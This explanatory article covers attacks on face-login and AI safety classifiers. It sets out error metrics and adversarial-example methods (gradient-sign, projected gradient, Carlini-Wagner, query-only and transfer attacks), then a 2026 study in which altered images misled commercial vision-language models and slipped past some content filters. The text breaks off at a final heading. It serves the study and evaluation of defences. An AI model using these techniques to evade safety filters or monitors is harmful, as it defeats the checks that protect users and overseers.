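# How learned recognition and safety classifiers are fooled, and how well claims of resistance survive testing

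## How recognition and safety classifiers decide, and how they are attacked

A classifier is a program that has learned from examples how to score an input and turn the score into a decision. Phone makers and banks use classifiers to recognise a customer's face or fingerprint. Safety classifiers screen for harmful material. AI companies use them to catch dangerous requests, and antivirus firms use them to catch malware. A thief may want to fool a bank's classifier so that it identifies him as the account holder, and someone who wants instructions for a weapon may want to get the request past an AI company's filter.

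Two research fields study how classifiers are fooled. Biometrics, the automated recognition of people by bodily or behavioural traits, has long dealt with presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph, mask or moulded finger up to a sensor. Machine learning studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered by computation to make a classifier err, although a person would still judge them correctly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial examples and related attacks from 2021 to July 2024. The two fields use different terms and testing practices, but the systems they test share most of their components. In both fields, a claim that a system cannot be fooled means little unless the reader knows which errors the testers counted and what sort of attacker they assumed.

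### One face login, step by step

When a customer opens a banking app and holds her phone up to her face, the camera captures a picture or a short video, and software finds the face in it, crops it and straightens it. The system must then decide whether a live face is in front of the camera and whether that face is the account holder's.

Presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, checks whether the camera is seeing a live face, and it also works by a score. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 PAD programs at NIST. Each program had to return a number between −1 (certainly no attack) and +1 (certainly an attack). A threshold on that scale turns the number into a yes or a no.

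The matcher answers the question of identity. A neural network reduces the picture to an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it so that two pictures of one person give lists that lie close together, while pictures of different people give lists that lie further apart. The bank already holds such a list, the template, from the day the customer enrolled. The matcher then computes how similar the new list $a$ is to the template $b$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

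$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. If the bank has set its threshold at 0.60 and the customer's picture scores 0.71, the matcher reports a match. If the PAD score is also on the harmless side of its own threshold, the bank gives her access.

A biometric check needs a threshold for how closely a new measurement must match the stored one, whereas a password is either right or wrong. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for online accounts, attribute the need for a threshold to noisy sensor measurements and to people never presenting themselves in quite the same way twice. The system therefore has to tolerate some difference between the two measurements, and attackers exploit that tolerance.

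A safety classifier ends in the same steps. When a chatbot receives a request, software splits the text into short pieces and converts them into numbers, a network returns a score, and the service blocks the request if the score is above the threshold. A suspicious file is a different input, but the rest of the process is the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or web page to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It treats each detector as a probability $p$ and a fixed threshold, and computes all its error rates from those two.

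A safety classifier judges an input by what it has learned about harmful and harmless inputs in general, because it has no enrolled template to compare the input with. This makes it more like PAD than like the matcher. Both PAD and safety classifiers sort inputs into attacks and ordinary traffic, and both depend on which attacks happened to be in their training data.

### The error rates

Every threshold can fail in two directions, and the two fields have a name for nearly every case.

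| Rate | Out of all … | … the share for which |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | comparisons between different people, with no attempt at deception | the matcher reports a match |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | comparisons of people with their own templates | the matcher reports no match |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | attacks of one kind | PAD takes the attack for a genuine user |
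| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | presentations by genuine users | PAD takes the user for an attacker |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | impersonation attempts with one kind of artefact | the whole system, PAD and matcher together, accepts |
| False negative rate of a safety classifier | harmful inputs | the classifier lets the input pass |
| False positive rate of a safety classifier | harmless inputs | the classifier raises an alarm |

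The false match rate is the easiest of these to misread because it doesn't measure deliberate impersonation. Testers obtain it by comparing people's recordings with other people's templates, and nobody in the test tries to look like anybody else. A rate of one in 10,000 therefore doesn't mean that one in 10,000 deliberate impostors gets in. It describes what biometricians call zero-effort impostors, strangers who present their own faces. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of an industry body that certifies login technology, state that the equivalent rate for a complete login attempt gives no information about a dedicated attack. NIST gives the same limitation as one reason it allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device.

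A system can meet NIST's limits for login and still offer weak protection against a prepared attacker. The guidelines require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for strangers. For attackers with an artefact, they recommend an acceptance rate below 7%, a limit 700 times as high. They also permit up to ten failed attempts in a row before the system must impose a delay, if it has presentation attack detection. Ten tries at one in 10,000 give a stranger about a 0.1% chance of getting in, while ten independent tries at 7% would give the attacker about a 52% chance. The 52% is probably too high for someone who holds up the same mask ten times, since a mask that fails once tends to fail again for the same reason, though the attacker can change the lighting or the mask.

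IAPAR needs some care as well, because an artefact has to do two things to succeed. It must get past PAD, and it must resemble the account holder closely enough for the matcher:

$$\text{IAPAR} = \text{APCER} \times (\text{share of undetected attacks that also match})$$

If presentation attack detection (PAD) misses 20% of masks and half of those match the target person, the system accepts 10%. A low impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) can come from good detection or from masks that don't match the target well. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports an example that Stephanie Schuckers, who directs a biometrics research centre in the United States, gave at an industry conference. Her laboratory tried two face-swapping apps. One produced a video in which every frame matched the target person, while the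 other's looked convincing at a glance but had no matching frames. She added that in most public collections of deepfakes used to train detectors, the fakes do not match the people they are supposed to show.

A system that rejects everyone has a perfect IAPAR of zero, which is presumably why the 2023 revision of the international PAD standard introduced a combined figure, RIAPAR. The new rate combines rejected genuine users with accepted fakes, according to a vendor's explanation reported in Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*.

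### Moving the threshold

The trade-off between the two kinds of error follows directly from the definitions. Ngan and colleagues write them as follows, for $N$ scores $b_i$ from genuine users and $P$ scores $p_i$ from attacks, with $H(x)$ equal to 1 when $x$ is zero or more and to 0 otherwise:

$$\text{BPCER}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(b_i - T), \qquad \text{APCER}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} H(p_i - T)$$

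BPCER is the share of genuine users who score at or above the threshold $T$, and APCER is the share of attacks that score below it. Raising $T$ makes the system flag fewer genuine users but miss more attacks.

The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms depends on the kind of attack. NIST tested the programs on one kind of artefact that it has not disclosed, using 619 attack pictures and about 21,000 pictures of genuine users. With its threshold set to flag 1% of genuine pictures (about 210), a program from the Taiwanese company Cyberlink missed 13% of the attacks (about 80). With the threshold set to miss only 1% of attacks (about 6), it flagged 20.7% of genuine pictures (about 4,400). For flexible silicone masks, the best program faced almost no trade-off, because its scores for masks and for real faces hardly overlapped. It missed none of 207 mask pictures while flagging 1% of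 genuine ones.

Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and only a better score reduces both. Ngan and colleagues suggest that an airport gate, where fraud is rare and long queues are a problem, should keep false alarms low and accept some misses, while a bank should keep misses low and accept some false alarms. For safety classifiers, *Confidently Wrong* proposes a measure that is relevant to the same choice. It is the average of $1 - p$, the detector's confidence that the input was safe, over the attacks the detector missed. If the threshold is 0.5 and the missed attacks scored 0.45, lowering it slightly would catch them with few extra false alarms. If they scored 0.02, a threshold low enough to catch them would raise too many false alarms to be usable.

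### When attacks are rare

None of the rates so far depends on how common attacks are, but the share of alarms that are real attacks depends on it heavily. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 login sessions, 100 of them attacks, and its PAD system has an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 3%. The system catches 95 attacks and misses 5. It also flags 3% of the 99,900 genuine sessions, or 2,997. Of the 3,092 alarms, only 95, or about 3%, are real attacks.

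The general formula appears in *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting fraudulent websites. With $R$ for the share of attacks that the classifier catches, FPR for the share of harmless inputs that it flags and $r$ for the share of attacks in the traffic, the proportion of alarms that are real, called precision, is

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{R \cdot r}{R \cdot r + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-r)}$$

When $r$ is one in a thousand, harmless traffic is so much larger that even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Moving the threshold can reduce the false alarms, but more attacks then get through. If the bank brought BPCER down to 0.3% and APCER rose to 20% as a result, it would catch 80 attacks, let 20 through and trouble about 300 genuine customers, and 21% of its alarms would be real. Whether fifteen more break-ins are worth 2,700 fewer annoyed customers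 depends on the money and harm involved, which error rates don't measure. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through similar figures and points to a remedy that leaves the detector unchanged. A defence that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless contacts has a precision of 8.3% when one contact in a thousand is an attack, and 47.6% when one in a hundred is. A bank can therefore raise its precision by checking only before large transfers, where attacks are presumably more concentrated.

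Measurements on a real safety classifier match this arithmetic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines programs that watch AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) for signs that an attacker has taken control of them. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had an 87.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. But when attacks made up 2% of the traffic and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, the detector produced 12.2 false alerts for each true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false positive rate therefore depends on the population of users as well as the detector, and a tester who picks easy harmless examples will get a misleadingly low rate.

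### Before the sensor, behind it, and in the numbers

An attacker can interfere with the login at three places. In a presentation attack, he shows the camera an artefact, such as a print, a tablet screen or a silicone mask, or his own face altered with makeup or a disguise. The camera works normally, but what it records is deceptive.

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds pictures or sound directly into the software behind it. At the conference that Biometric Update covered, Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium said this can happen at the camera feed, in the app or device, or between the app and the remote server. Attackers use virtual cameras, which are programs that imitate a camera, along with capture cards, emulated phones and software that swaps the data in transit. PAD may be of little use here, since an injected video need not contain any paper,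 screen or silicone to detect. In NIST's trial, error rates rose for all the programs when pictures of prints and tablets were zoomed in until the edges and the attacker's hands were out of frame, which suggests that some of the programs relied on those clues. Testers therefore treat the two problems separately. NIST's trial excluded injection, and the European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* excludes the testing of presentation attacks. The main defence against injection is to verify that the data came from a real sensor, and NIST recommends that services do this.

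In an adversarial example, the attacker makes small changes to the pixel values, or to whatever else the classifier takes in, to push its score across the threshold. The attacker may inject the changed input directly, or print the pattern and hold it up to the camera, in which case it must still work after the lens and lighting have altered it. Presentation and injection describe how an input reaches the classifier, so either can deliver an adversarial example.

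A safety classifier that reads text has no sensor to deceive, and anyone with an account can send it any string of characters. An attacker on a face login gets roughly that level of access only by injection. Still, the attacker doesn't have quite as much control over text as over pixels, because he changes words or bytes and the software turns them into the numbers that enter the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that research on adversarial examples often assumes direct control over those numbers, which can be hard to reverse-engineer for language and malware.

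### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Attacks on biometric systems aim at either impersonation or evasion. Impersonation means passing for a particular other person, for instance to get into her account. Evasion means not being recognised as oneself, for instance by a camera that checks faces against a watchlist, or when enrolling a second time under another name. Evasion is usually easier, because any wrong answer will do. An ordinary surgical mask was one of the evasion attacks in NIST's trial, and it would be useless for impersonation. Machine learning researchers similarly distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong answer, from untargeted ones. Attackers of a safety classifier normally want it to label something harmful as harmless. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning uses "evasion" more broadly than biometrics does, for any altered input to a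 finished model, including a picture made to impersonate somebody.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he knows everything about the system, including its structure, its internal parameters and any defence built around it. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing of this and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Other attackers have partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters, or can see the exact score instead of only a yes or no. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, but Carlini and colleagues want defences tested white-box. They follow a principle that cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century, which is to assume that the enemy knows the design and to keep only a key secret. A system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, but a system tested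 only against the less informed attacker may still fail against the other.

They add that a proper secret must be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. A face meets neither condition. NIST notes that a photograph is enough to capture a face, that people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch, and that biometric traits "do not constitute secrets." A face login's security therefore depends far more on the detector and the sensor than on the face.

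The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change an input. If $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $D$ a measure of distance, the attack counts only if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$. For pictures, $D$ is often the largest change to any single pixel. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an $\epsilon$ of 8 lets the attacker make every pixel up to 8 steps lighter or darker, which people hardly notice. Other measures count the changed pixels or add up the changes over the whole picture. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) applies this scheme to language models and also limits the attacker's computing effort. But text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly darker pixel, since adding one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. For malware, the sensible condition is that the altered program still does its damage,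 however different the file looks.

Real attackers are not bound by a limit on how much they can change an input. Someone using a banking app alone at home can show the camera anything, even a rubber mask, because no attendant is there to object. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits allowing only small changes match real threats badly, but defend them because they make a claim precise enough to refute, and because a system that fails within a tight limit will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom. A system that resists attacks within the limit may still fail outside it.

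### Why ordinary accuracy says little about an opponent

In the bank example, a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of sessions. Measuring separate error rates for attacks and genuine users fixes this problem with accuracy. But any error rate measured on a fixed set of inputs is still an average over that set, while an attacker searches outside that set for an input that works and then reuses it.

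Carlini and colleagues put numbers on the difference. Imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million inputs at random has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a single failure, and will in all likelihood report a perfect record. Someone who can search for the failure, by following the score uphill or by knowing how the system works, may find it in an afternoon. In the notation of machine learning, ordinary testing estimates the average loss $\mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)]$, where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the right answer and $L$ a penalty for getting it wrong. Testing against an opponent aims at

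$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

The maximum inside the brackets represents the opponent, who replaces each input with the worst altered version they can make. A few hundred or thousand samples are enough to estimate an ordinary average, but testers usually can't compute the maximum exactly because there are too many possible alterations to try. Instead, they run an attack and count the errors it finds.

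A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack may mean either that the system is sound or that the attack was poor. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a test with a fixed attacker is relevant only to the extent that we would expect that attacker to find errors if they exist. Where the researchers suspected that a defence merely hid its errors from the usual attack, they built a different attack, and the measured accuracy fell dramatically.

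## Laboratory experiments with altered digital inputs

Researchers can measure how hard an attacker has to search to find a classifier's errors. They usually take a trained classifier and a set of pictures it mostly gets right, alter the pixel values by computation, feed the altered files directly to the classifier without using a camera, and count the mistakes. These experiments often use three public picture collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

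### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network $f$ give a picture $x$ a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The quantity $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between black (0) and white (1). This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a real network. They approximated a solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label $l$, adjusting the weight until they had a small change that still produced the wrong label.

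They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network. AlexNet, a photograph classifier, labelled one randomly chosen picture after another an ostrich once it had been altered. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

Random noise did far less damage than computed changes. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

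### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Let $L(x)$ be the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer, and let $g_i$ be its gradient at input $i$, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that input rises. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i$$

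The perturbation budget lets the attacker choose each $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. The terms of the sum don't affect one another, so he makes each as large as possible, with $+\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right), \qquad L(x') \approx L(x) + \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

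Only the sign of each $g_i$ matters, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and the attacker gains nothing by changing an unimportant pixel less. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds a step that resets any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one. The attack takes one gradient computation, the kind developers run millions of times in training, but it requires the network's parameters.

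Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 10,000 inputs (the pixels of a 100 by 100 grey picture) by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker may change each input by 0.02, about five steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If he gives every change the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and the score rises by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. If he picks the signs at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0002 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.02, a hundred times less. If the score starts 1.5 below the threshold, the matched signs push it across, while random signs would have to move it by 75 standard deviations.

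The gap is wider for larger pictures. With 40,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the chosen signs move the score by 8 and random signs move it by about 0.04. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks behave enough like these linear sums to fail in the same way.

Their measurements fitted this. For a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens, where the formula is exact, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that sorted all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These tests used an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. A change of that size is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. On a photograph from ImageNet, a change equal to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file made the network GoogLeNet change its answer.

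### Many small steps

A real network's loss is curved, so the gradient at the original picture may point the wrong way by the end of a large step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

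where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings any value that has gone beyond the budget back to its edge. Take a pixel with the value 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The pixel may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts it at a random value in that range, say 105. If the gradient is positive, the pixel goes to 107 and then to 109, which $\Pi$ cuts back to 108. If the gradient later turns negative, the pixel moves down again. All the other pixels move at the same time, and the attacker can repeat the whole procedure from other random starting points and keep the worst result.

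Attacks with more steps cause errors that a one-step attack misses. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven small steps and 45.8% after twenty. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. On a hardened MNIST network, accuracy was 95.6% after the one-step attack and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, a total of 2,000 gradient computations per picture.

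Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on a few pictures, and the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse inputs, but acknowledged that isolated, much worse ones may exist. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on classifiers of clothing pictures. The attack took 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and the loss levelled off before the last step. Both results suggest that extending the same search soon adds little. The search may still miss some errors, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true figure.

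The results of a test also depend on how well the attack is programmed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of the attacks achieved. One variant of projected gradient descent scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Two laboratories could therefore report using the same attack and reach very different conclusions about the same classifier.

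### The smallest change that works

Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and looks for the worst error inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. Before a network reports probabilities, it computes a raw score $Z_i$ for each class $i$. Their attack minimises

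$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'), \; -\kappa\right)$$

The function $f$ is positive as long as some other class scores higher than $t$, and reaches zero when $t$ ties with the highest-scoring other class. Setting $\kappa$ above zero makes the attack continue until $t$ leads by that margin. The weight $c$ controls the trade-off between keeping the change small and getting the wrong label. If $c$ is too small, the image hardly changes. Too large a value produces the wrong label with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest $c$ that worked, narrowing the range over 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each.

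That makes up to 200,000 gradient computations for one picture and one target label, although 1,000 steps usually gave most of a round's benefit. They kept pixel values valid by writing each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and letting the search change $w$ freely. At the end they rounded every pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255 so that the changes would still work after the image was saved.

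The attack succeeded on every picture tested, even against networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In an extreme case on ImageNet, changing only the last bit of each pixel's value was enough to fool the network.

Carlini and Wagner also tried seven versions of $f$ on one MNIST network. Two of the versions had the same form, but one used the raw scores $Z$ and the other the final probabilities. On the same pictures, with the hardest target labels, the raw-score version succeeded every time and the probability version only 18% of the time. Anyone who had tried only the probability version might have concluded that the network resisted about four attacks in five. Carlini and Wagner attributed the poor results of two other versions to their gradients, which were tiny near the original picture and grew exponentially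 farther from it, so no single $c$ suited the whole search.

### Attacks that only query the model

A black-box attacker can't compute a gradient, but he can estimate one if the service returns an exact score. In the linear example, he could raise each input slightly in turn, see whether the score goes up or down, and restore the input before trying the next. After 10,001 queries (one for the original and one for each input), he would know the sign of every weight and could make the full move of 2.

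He can get by with fewer queries if he changes all the inputs at once. He adds a random pattern $u_k$ of pluses and minuses, scaled down by a small factor $h$, and records how far the score $s$ moves. After $K$ patterns he averages them, each weighted by the movement it caused:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{s(x + h u_k) - s(x)}{h} \, u_k$$

With 2,500 patterns, this method gets about 69% of the 10,000 signs right, and the attacker can then move the score by about 0.77. With only 100 patterns, he gets 54% of the signs right and can move the score by 0.16, which is still eight times the typical effect of random noise. Real attacks need more queries because a network isn't linear and the attacker must repeat the estimate as he goes. Pictures also contain more numbers than this example. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes in 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers,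 so testing them one at a time would take more than 268,000 queries for a single step.

If the service answers only yes or no, small changes to the original picture reveal nothing, because the answer stays the same. The attacker can instead start from a different picture that already gets the answer he wants, and blend it towards the original until the answer flips. Each query halves the range that contains the flip, so ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. At that point even tiny random patterns can change the answer, and averaging them again gives him the direction of the boundary between the two answers. He then moves along the boundary towards the original, finds the crossing point again and repeats the process.

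This attacker can still make progress when the score is hidden. In the linear example, 2,500 yes-or-no answers taken right at the threshold give about 65% of the signs correctly, against 69% with exact scores. Most of the queries come from repetition, since 20 rounds of that size would take about 50,000. Limiting attempts therefore hinders the attacker more than hiding the score does. NIST's limit of ten failures in a row would hold him up at a face login, but a picture filter may answer thousands of queries from a paying customer without anyone noticing.

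### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker with full access to a different network can avoid most of those queries by computing the adversarial example on that network and then sending it to the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this in their first experiments. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained networks on each, and computed changes designed to fool a network trained on one half. A network of the same design trained on the other half misclassified only 5.9% of the altered pictures, compared with its ordinary error rate of about 2%. When they enlarged the changes from a typical size of 0.06 to 0.1, its error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error rate of only 2.7%. A network of a different design, trained on the same half as the attacked one, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples.

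The attacker therefore needs a substitute that has learned something similar to what the target has learned. He may find one among published models. Otherwise, Carlini and Wagner point out, he can train one by querying the target and using its outputs as labels for his own pictures. They also found that high-confidence examples, made with a larger $\kappa$, transferred from an ordinary network to one with defensive distillation. An example that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may well not cross another's, so the attacker moves it well past the first network's boundary.

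A black-box test that computes its examples on a poorly chosen substitute network can make the target look much safer than it is. When Mądry and colleagues ran the seven-step attack directly on their hardened CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the examples on a separately trained copy of that network, and 86.0% when they used a copy trained only on ordinary pictures, close to the 87.3% the hardened network achieved with no attack.

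### Vision-language models in 2026

Until recently, most such experiments produced a wrong label from a research network. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, the systems behind chatbots that answer questions about pictures. The six models were commercial or widely used, and five had been released between February and April 2026. The researchers did not know the parameters or design of the closed models, and used several public CLIP-type networks as substitutes. These networks convert pictures and captions into embeddings in a common space, so that a photograph and its description end up close together.

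They chose a target picture or phrase and altered the original picture $x_0$ so that its embedding moved towards the target's on all the substitutes at once:

$$\max_x \sum_{f} \cos\left(f(x), f(\text{target})\right) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

A face matcher compares two people using the same cosine similarity. The search used plain projected gradient descent with 15,000 steps and could normally change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. It also varied the picture slightly at each step, a known way to improve transfer to other models.

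In one experiment, they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, towards the phrase "fake news", and asked every model about each photograph's authenticity five times. In another, they altered photographs of ten celebrities, each towards each of the other nine, and asked the models who was in the resulting 90 pictures.

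| Model | Judged the real event fake | Named the celebrity the attacker chose | Failed to name the real celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | excluded | excluded |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
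| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | excluded | excluded |

Zhang and colleagues left GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the celebrity test because both decline to identify people in pictures. Evasion was again much easier than impersonation, as the last two columns show. The ranking of the models is less reliable than the finding that all of them sometimes failed. The test used eight photographs and collected 40 answers per model, so Claude's 37.5% represents 15 answers, and another eight photographs might have produced a different order.

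The success rates depend heavily on the budget. At 4 out of 255, hardly any picture made a model name the chosen celebrity, and the attack worked considerably more often at 16 than at 8. Pictures with prominent writing were harder to attack, presumably because the models read text well. Zhang and colleagues had to raise the budget to 32 to make a box of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, look like a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models then called the drug safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it and gave the right warning.

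Not every kind of manipulation transfers reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pictures designed to make a model break its rules transferred unreliably. They contrast these with pictures designed only to make a model misread the image, and cite a 2025 paper by Li and others that claimed success rates above 90% for such pictures against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Zhang and colleagues' own attack also got altered pictures past some content filters.

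It is less certain whether people would notice the changes. The experiments mostly rely on the pixel limit to keep a picture recognisable, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. A large enough limit doesn't keep pictures recognisable at all. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy at an $\epsilon$ of 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, although changing each pixel by more than 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A limit of 8 out of 255 is far smaller, but Zhang and colleagues admit that even limits of 4 or 8 can leave visible traces in high-resolution pictures. Three chatbots that had said an original and its altered version showed different people could identify the altered one when asked which picture someone had manipulated.

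A success in these experiments shows that an error exists within the budget and that a known method can find it, but not that anyone would have reason to exploit it. Critics of the field have long objected that real attackers seldom need to hide their changes from people. Zhang and colleagues accept this for most earlier demonstrations, but argue that a hidden change becomes useful when a person and a model look at the same picture and the person trusts the model's verdict. In one of their tests, all the models chose an Apple Watch over a cheaper Samsung watch until a change of 4 out of 255 made the Apple Watch resemble a toy made of sweets, after which most of them switched. A dishonest seller would have a motive to alter a competitor's photograph this way, but would also need a way to get the altered picture into the listing. Zhang and colleagues attacked working commercial systems, but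 they describe criminal attacks of this kind only as something that might start to happen.

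## Mathematical explanations and guarantees

Researchers have studied adversarial examples since 2013, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports no consensus on their cause and no strong defence that works universally. The cause affects what a developer can promise. Better training could remove the errors if they come from the way developers train networks, but some may be unavoidable if they follow from the data.

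### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity, as in the earlier example with 10,000 inputs. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography", because a linear classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when the picture contains much stronger ones. This explanation holds only if real networks are nearly linear around each picture.

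*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and their slope changes at the border between two regions. If the explanation were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. They lay in different ones, and the direction of the one-step attack crossed more borders than a random direction did. The paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. A looser version may still hold, since a score can pass through many slightly different slopes and still rise most of the way. But linearity alone doesn't explain why a network gives weight to such faint patterns.

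*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a rival account. If all the training pictures were points on a sheet of paper, with cats on the left and dogs on the right, a flat surface separating them could stand upright or lean almost flat over the paper. Both surfaces would sort the points equally well, but with the leaning one, a point would have to rise only slightly off the paper to end up on the wrong side. Ordinary pictures hardly vary in that direction, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

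### Useful but fragile features

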